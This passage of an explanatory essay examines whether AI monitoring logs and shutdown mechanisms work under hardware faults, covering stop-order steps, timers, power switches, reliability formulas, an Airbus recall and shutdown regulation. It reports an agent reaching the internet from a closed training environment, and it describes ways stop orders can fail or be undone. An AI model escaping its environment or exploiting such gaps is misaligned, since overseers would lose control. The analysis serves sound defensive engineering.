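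The tool that translates activations into text offers another check. If a fault garbles the description, the activation reconstructed from it should differ more than usual from the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this difference to train the tool but did not test it as a fault detector. Reconstruction is imperfect even on healthy hardware, so small errors could go unnoticed.

Logs need an end-to-end check, which compares what the reader receives with what the sender wrote. The program that creates each record numbers it and computes a checksum before sending it. The reader recomputes the checksum and looks for gaps in the numbering. A checksum computed later, on a storage server, would miss errors introduced before then, as ECC does.

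If each log record includes the checksum of the previous record, a record that is later changed will no longer match the checksum stored in the next one. This does not reveal records missing from the end of the log, but the sender can make those detectable by regularly reporting its latest record number to a separate machine. A monitor that never ran creates no records, so an operator should also compare the number of agent actions with the number of valid scores in the log.

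This count also matters outside the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing measures of how well people and monitors oversee the actions of AI agents. If such a measure counted every action that passed through a monitor, it would include actions whose score was NaN.

Independent evaluators could test some of these points. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that evaluators work inside AI companies and check, among other claims, whether monitors cover every internal use of a model and would detect an agent operating outside its developer's control. Anthropic now asks its outside partners to verify the configuration of the test environment before every cybersecurity evaluation. Neither measure is aimed at hardware faults, but evaluators could extend the tests to cover them by running a monitor on chips known to be defective,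 as researchers have already done when training models.

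## Whether a shutdown mechanism will work when it is needed

A monitor's alarm helps only if someone or something then stops the system. Developers can train a model to accept being stopped, but a shutdown mechanism also has to work when that training has failed. The mechanism's own software and hardware can fail too, and because it may go unused for months, a fault can stay hidden until an emergency.

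On 20 September 2026, an agent at OpenAI reached the public internet from a closed training environment, and the training run did not stop automatically as it should have. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query. A staff member acknowledged the alert three minutes later, but staff did not end the run by hand until about two and a half hours after the alert. Nothing in the account points to a hardware fault.

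### The steps of a stop order

A stop order involves deciding to stop, checking that the order is genuine, sending it, carrying it out on each machine, and confirming the stop. OpenAI has described how one such system, Control Room, works. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, a monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's ID to Control Room, which marks the job as ended. When the job next requests model output, the inference engine (the program that runs the model) checks the job's permission and rejects the request. A cache of recent permissions can delay the stop by up to 35 seconds, and OpenAI is working to make it immediate.

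A fault at any step can either let a dangerous job continue or stop a healthy one.

| Step | How a fault can prevent a stop | How a fault can cause a needless stop |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | A wrong score hides the danger | A wrong score raises a false alarm |
| Authentication | A genuine order looks forged | A false order looks genuine |
| Transmission | The order gets lost or names the wrong job | The order names a healthy job |
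| Action | A machine reads "ended" as "running" | A machine reads "running" as "ended" |
| Confirmation | A machine reports a stop that has not happened | A report gets lost, so staff cut the power to other jobs as well |

Authentication usually relies on a digital signature, a number computed from the message and a secret key. If a single bit of the message or the signature changes, the check fails. This blocks forged orders, but a machine with a defective circuit might also reject every genuine one. A rejected stop order should therefore raise an alarm, and a second machine should recheck it.

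A corrupted job ID can make a shutdown order stop the wrong job and leave the dangerous one running. If jobs are numbered consecutively, flipping the lowest bit of 1,000 gives 1,001, which is the next job's ID. Long random IDs avoid this because a corrupted one will almost certainly match no job. The system must then report an error, but some programs report success when told to stop an unknown job, because the job may already have ended.

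The action step is harder for large jobs. Suppose a job runs on 1,250 servers with eight GPUs each, and each server has a 0.1% chance of failing to stop when ordered. The chance that all of them stop is only 0.999^1,250, or about 29%. This hardly matters in ordinary training, because every step requires gradients from all the machines and one stopped server holds up the rest. But newer training systems can continue without a failed part of the cluster, as Google's did for Gemini 2.5. Servers that answer users or run agents don't depend on one another, so any that fail to stop will keep working after the others have stopped.

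Features that protect against ordinary failures can undo a deliberate shutdown. ByteDance's software restarts a job after many kinds of failure, and software like this could restart a job that was stopped on purpose unless it has a record that the stop was deliberate. Stan, citing Bloomberg, notes that large models run across data centres designed to have no single point of failure, and that a developer may not control all of them.

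Stopping the model's output does not necessarily stop what the model has started. Control Room acts when a job makes its next request, so a program that an agent has already launched on another computer could keep running. The operator has to find and end such programs separately.

A defective processor may fail to carry out a shutdown command and still signal that it succeeded, so the operator needs independent evidence that the job has stopped. A separate device can provide this by measuring the server's power use or network traffic. Without such confirmation, the operator should assume the job is still running.

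### Missed stops and needless stops

Engineers can often make missed shutdowns rarer by accepting more unnecessary ones. For example, if a program stores a job's status as one bit, a single flip turns "ended" into "running". The program might instead store "running" as 10100101 and "ended" as 01011010, and run the job only if it finds the first pattern. All eight bits would then have to flip to turn "ended" into "running", while one flip in the "running" pattern would stop the job. This protection depends on the circuit that compares the patterns working correctly.

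Separate stop channels involve the same choice. Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of missing a real emergency and a 1% chance per day of raising a false alarm, and the errors are independent.

| Rule | Misses a real emergency | Stops needlessly that day |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two channels can stop the job | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Both of two channels must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |
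| Two of three channels must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The best rule depends on how much disruption a needless stop causes. For a large training job, the disruption is fairly small. One false stop a week would have added only about 2% to the unexpected stops in Meta's Llama 3 run, so developers can let either channel stop a training run. A false stop is more disruptive for a service with millions of users, which makes the two-of-three rule more attractive. Staff may also start to override false stops if they are frequent, as with false alarms.

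### Timers that stop a job unless renewed

A timer can make stopping the default. For example, a controller gives each machine permission to run for 30 seconds and renews it every ten. To stop a job, the controller doesn't renew its permission. The stop doesn't depend on a message getting through, and the job also stops if the controller or the network crashes. However, a job can run for up to 30 seconds after the controller decides to stop it.

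Such a timer also has to tolerate an occasional lost message. With 10,000 machines, the controller sends 86.4 million renewals a day. If one in 1,000 fails at random and a single missed renewal stops a machine, there will be 86,400 needless stops a day. Requiring three missed renewals in a row reduces this to about one every 12 days. Real network failures are less random, and a 30-second outage would stop all the machines together.

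Timers handle crashes well, but silent corruption can still make them fail. Many programs store a deadline as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. For a deadline in December 2026, flipping one particular bit from 0 to 1 postpones it by eight and a half years. The machine can guard against this by rejecting any deadline more than 30 seconds away. A similar check would be useful for the cache in Control Room, because a permission that never expired would keep the job running after the order to stop.

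Many cars and industrial machines use a watchdog, a separate chip with its own clock that resets the processor unless it receives a regular signal. A simple watchdog can miss silent errors, because a processor that calculates wrongly may still send the signal on time. More advanced watchdogs send the processor a small calculation and reset it if the answer is late or wrong. This catches some silent errors, but only in the circuits that the calculation uses.

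The same principle works for human decisions. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced a rule in August 2026 that stops a flagged process unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. A working timer of this kind would have ended the September run two hours earlier.

### Cutting the power

A power switch can stop a computer without any software. In a common design, an electromagnet holds the switch closed against a spring. Pressing an emergency button interrupts the current to the magnet, and the spring opens the switch. A broken control wire has the same effect, so the most likely failures stop the computer.

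Cutting the servers' power with a physical switch avoids almost all the faults described above, because no calculation on the server can keep the switch closed. But the switch's contacts can weld together, leaving the power on. A data centre also has batteries and generators that take over when the mains supply fails, so the switch must sit between them and the servers. Servers may restart when the power returns, and cutting the power erases any evidence in working memory. Copies of the model in other data centres would be unaffected.

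Developers have good reason to try a software shutdown first and keep the power switch as a backup. The two methods share few causes of failure, so the switch is a better backup than another copy of the same software.

### How often a rarely used safeguard fails

Factories and chemical plants have long relied on shutdown systems that may go unused for years. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, measures such a system by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it will not work when needed.

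A fault in an unused system stays hidden until the next test or emergency. Suppose hidden faults arise at a rate of λ per hour, and engineers test the system every *T* hours and repair any fault they find. At time *t* after a test, the chance that a fault is present is about λ*t*. The average over the whole interval is

(1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ λ*t* d*t* = λ*T*/2.

A shutdown mechanism that develops an average of one hidden fault per million hours and is tested every year (8,760 hours) has a 0.44% average chance of failing when it is needed. Monthly tests reduce this to 0.04%, because a fault then stays hidden for only about two weeks on average.

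Adding a second channel also helps, but much less than simple multiplication would suggest. If either of two independent channels can stop the system, it fails only when both have a hidden fault, which has an average probability of (λ*T*)²/3. With yearly tests, that is 0.0026%. But some causes disable both channels, such as a shared power supply or a defect in a chip design that both use. If β is the share of faults with a common cause, the probability becomes

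((1 − β)λ*T*)²/3 + βλ*T*/2.

With β = 5%, the first term is 0.002% and the second 0.022%, so the total is 0.024%. Common causes account for one in 20 faults in a channel but about nine in ten failures of the pair. A third channel of the same kind would remove most of the first term but barely change the second. Using a different chip, program or method would reduce the total more, because it lowers β.

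IEC 61508 divides safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. The table shows which level's numerical range each arrangement falls into.

| Arrangement | Failure on demand | Range |
|---|---|---|
| One channel, yearly tests | 0.44% | SIL 2 |
| One channel, monthly tests | 0.04% | SIL 3 |
| Two channels, yearly tests, β = 5% | 0.024% | SIL 3 |
| Two channels, monthly tests, β = 5% | 0.0018% | SIL 4 |

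To qualify for a level, a system must meet the standard's requirements for how engineers design and check it as well as the numerical target, because design errors don't arise at a steady rate λ. The setting that switched off Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers disabled them for every conversation on the affected platforms. More frequent tests would have exposed the problem sooner, but a second channel with the same setting would have failed too.

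The formulas also assume that each test finds every hidden fault, which is doubtful for silent corruption. Suppose a test finds only 90% of the faults, and the other 10% remain for the five years the equipment is in service. The chance of failure on demand is then 0.61% with yearly tests and 0.25% with monthly ones. Switching from yearly to monthly tests cuts the risk by a factor of about 2.4, compared with 12 when the test is perfect. Standard diagnostics miss most defective GPUs already in service, so running them more often would be a poor way to make a stop controller reliable.

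A better test extends the known-answer test of a monitor to the whole stop mechanism. The operator checks that the alarm triggers a stop command, that every server stops, and that the confirmation is correct. This test interrupts work, but developers routinely end jobs anyway. If they always used the emergency mechanism to do so, each planned end would also test the mechanism without any extra interruption.

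### Why car standards and GPU counts differ

ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to cars, sets a target of fewer than 10 dangerous failures per billion hours, or 10 FIT, for its strictest class of function, ASIL D, which can include steering and braking. ByteDance's count of silent corruption isn't directly comparable, because it isn't limited to dangerous failures, but it implies about 510 FIT per GPU, roughly 50 times the ASIL D target.

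The car target covers failures that make a function dangerous despite any built-in checks, while ByteDance counted every confirmed incident of silent corruption, whether or not it had a serious effect. The car target also applies to a whole function, including its sensors and motors, while ByteDance's rate is for one GPU. Carmakers usually calculate their figure from the failure rates of the parts before they sell the car, whereas ByteDance observed its incidents in use and probably missed some.

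The figures can still show how much protection a GPU would need. To get from 510 FIT to 10, at least 98% of the incidents would have to be harmless or caught in time. A function that depends on eight GPUs starts at 4,080 FIT and would need 99.75%. Both percentages are too low, because they let silent corruption take up the entire 10 FIT and leave none for crashes, sensor faults or wiring faults.

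A failure rate per hour suits systems in constant use, such as steering, because a failure can be dangerous at once. A failed shutdown mechanism does no harm until someone needs it, so the better measure is the probability that it fails when needed. A monitor that must approve every action is more like steering, since any wrong approval can let harm through immediately.

### The Airbus recall of November 2025

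An aircraft can't switch off its flight computers when one of them behaves strangely, so it needs other computers that can take over. A recall of Airbus jets shows what this redundancy can and can't do. On 28 November 2025, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls, based on its analysis of a recent event on an A320 (Airbus, 2025). The fix could affect about 6,000 jets (Kammel and Philip, 2025).

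The aircraft was probably a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancun to Newark on 30 October. According to French investigators cited in Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family*, it descended without a command for several seconds before the autopilot corrected the descent. *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), describes a limited pitch down and a brief loss of altitude. The autopilot stayed engaged throughout, and the rest of the flight was uneventful.

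The suspected cause was an elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which helps control the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. An A320 has two ELACs, and other computers can also move the elevators if both fail. EASA's directive does not mention what these computers did. The aircraft stayed under control, but if the ELAC was at fault, the redundancy did not prevent a wrong command from moving it. A backup can easily replace a computer that stops sending commands, but replacing one that sends plausible but wrong commands takes longer because something has to detect the error first.

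EASA calls the ELAC malfunction only a possible contributing factor, based on Airbus's preliminary assessment, and its directive does not mention radiation. The cause is therefore less certain than many accounts of a "solar radiation" recall suggest. EASA was more definite about the danger, warning that in the worst case the elevators could move without a command and stress the aircraft beyond what its structure can bear.

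EASA required airlines to replace or modify each affected ELAC before the aircraft's next flight after 29 November, except for short flights without passengers to a repair site. The US FAA (2026) issued a matching emergency order the same day as EASA. Airlines had to change from version L104 to version L103+. According to ch-aviation, older aircraft needed new hardware, while newer ones needed only a software change that took a few hours at most and essentially reversed a recent update.

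If reverting to the earlier software removed the danger on newer aircraft, the update had probably made the computer less able to tolerate corrupted data, even though its hardware was the same. A software update to an AI service could likewise remove a check that used to catch hardware faults, and ordinary tests on machines without faults would not reveal the loss. Developers could detect this by repeating their fault-injection tests after every update to a shutdown mechanism.

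The recall also shows how a common-cause failure can arise. Two computers running the same vulnerable software are exposed to the same radiation, as are the computers on thousands of other aircraft. In a data centre, an update usually reaches every stop controller, so a faulty version can affect them all. A developer that updates one channel at a time keeps a working backup.

### What companies and lawmakers require

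OpenAI has published the most specific requirements for stopping AI systems. 凤凰网 reports that Control Room covers all of the company's research jobs with frontier models and is being extended to other research. Its public services use a more centralised set-up with a separate way to withdraw a model. OpenAI also has a rule aimed at incidents like the one in September. It now runs frontier training without internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

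Control Room's fail-safe design also applies if someone switches the system off or tampers with it, but does little against silent corruption. The 35-second limit describes how long a successful stop takes, not how likely a stop is to succeed.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as a long-term aim and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. That concern is fair for a model's behaviour, which nobody can yet predict well, but it applies less to the shutdown mechanism, which is an ordinary engineered system. A safety case could already state how often the developer tests that mechanism and how likely it is to fail.

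Microsoft's draft code of conduct mainly governs how models should behave. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the 37-page draft was published on 14 September 2026 and should guide the company's models from 2027. It requires models to accept shutdown. A model that follows this rule won't resist a stop order, but that doesn't help if the order never reaches the servers.

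Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to covering hardware faults. It requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment, which developers may achieve through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. The word "faults" is broad enough to include silent corruption, but the article sets no limit on failure rates and prescribes no test. A backup also helps only if something detects that the main system is wrong. The article applies only to uses that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as certain medical and hiring systems, so it does not cover every large language model.

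US proposals focus on who can order a shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a dangerous system. CPO Magazine reports that developers who fail to shut one down could be fined up to $20 million a day. A rival Senate bill would leave control of shutdowns with the companies, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. Heavy fines give developers a strong reason to test their shutdown mechanisms, but the law would penalize a failed shutdown only after it happened.

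California's executive order of 18 September is more relevant to hidden faults, because it directs officials to check regularly that a kill switch for frontier models works, though it does not yet require one. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that the order calls for experts to consider a shutoff requirement alongside independent audits. If California adopts that requirement, how the switch is tested will matter more than how often, because an audit that only tries the switch on a healthy server would miss a machine that misreads one command in a thousand.

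None of these measures appears to address silent corruption by name. Illinois has passed a bill that would require developers to report critical safety failures within 72 hours, according to CPO Magazine, but developers can report only the failures they notice. Lawmakers could close part of this gap by borrowing from IEC 61508 and requiring developers to state a probability of failure on demand, test at fixed intervals and estimate common-cause failures. Developers would then have to look for hidden faults to justify their figures.
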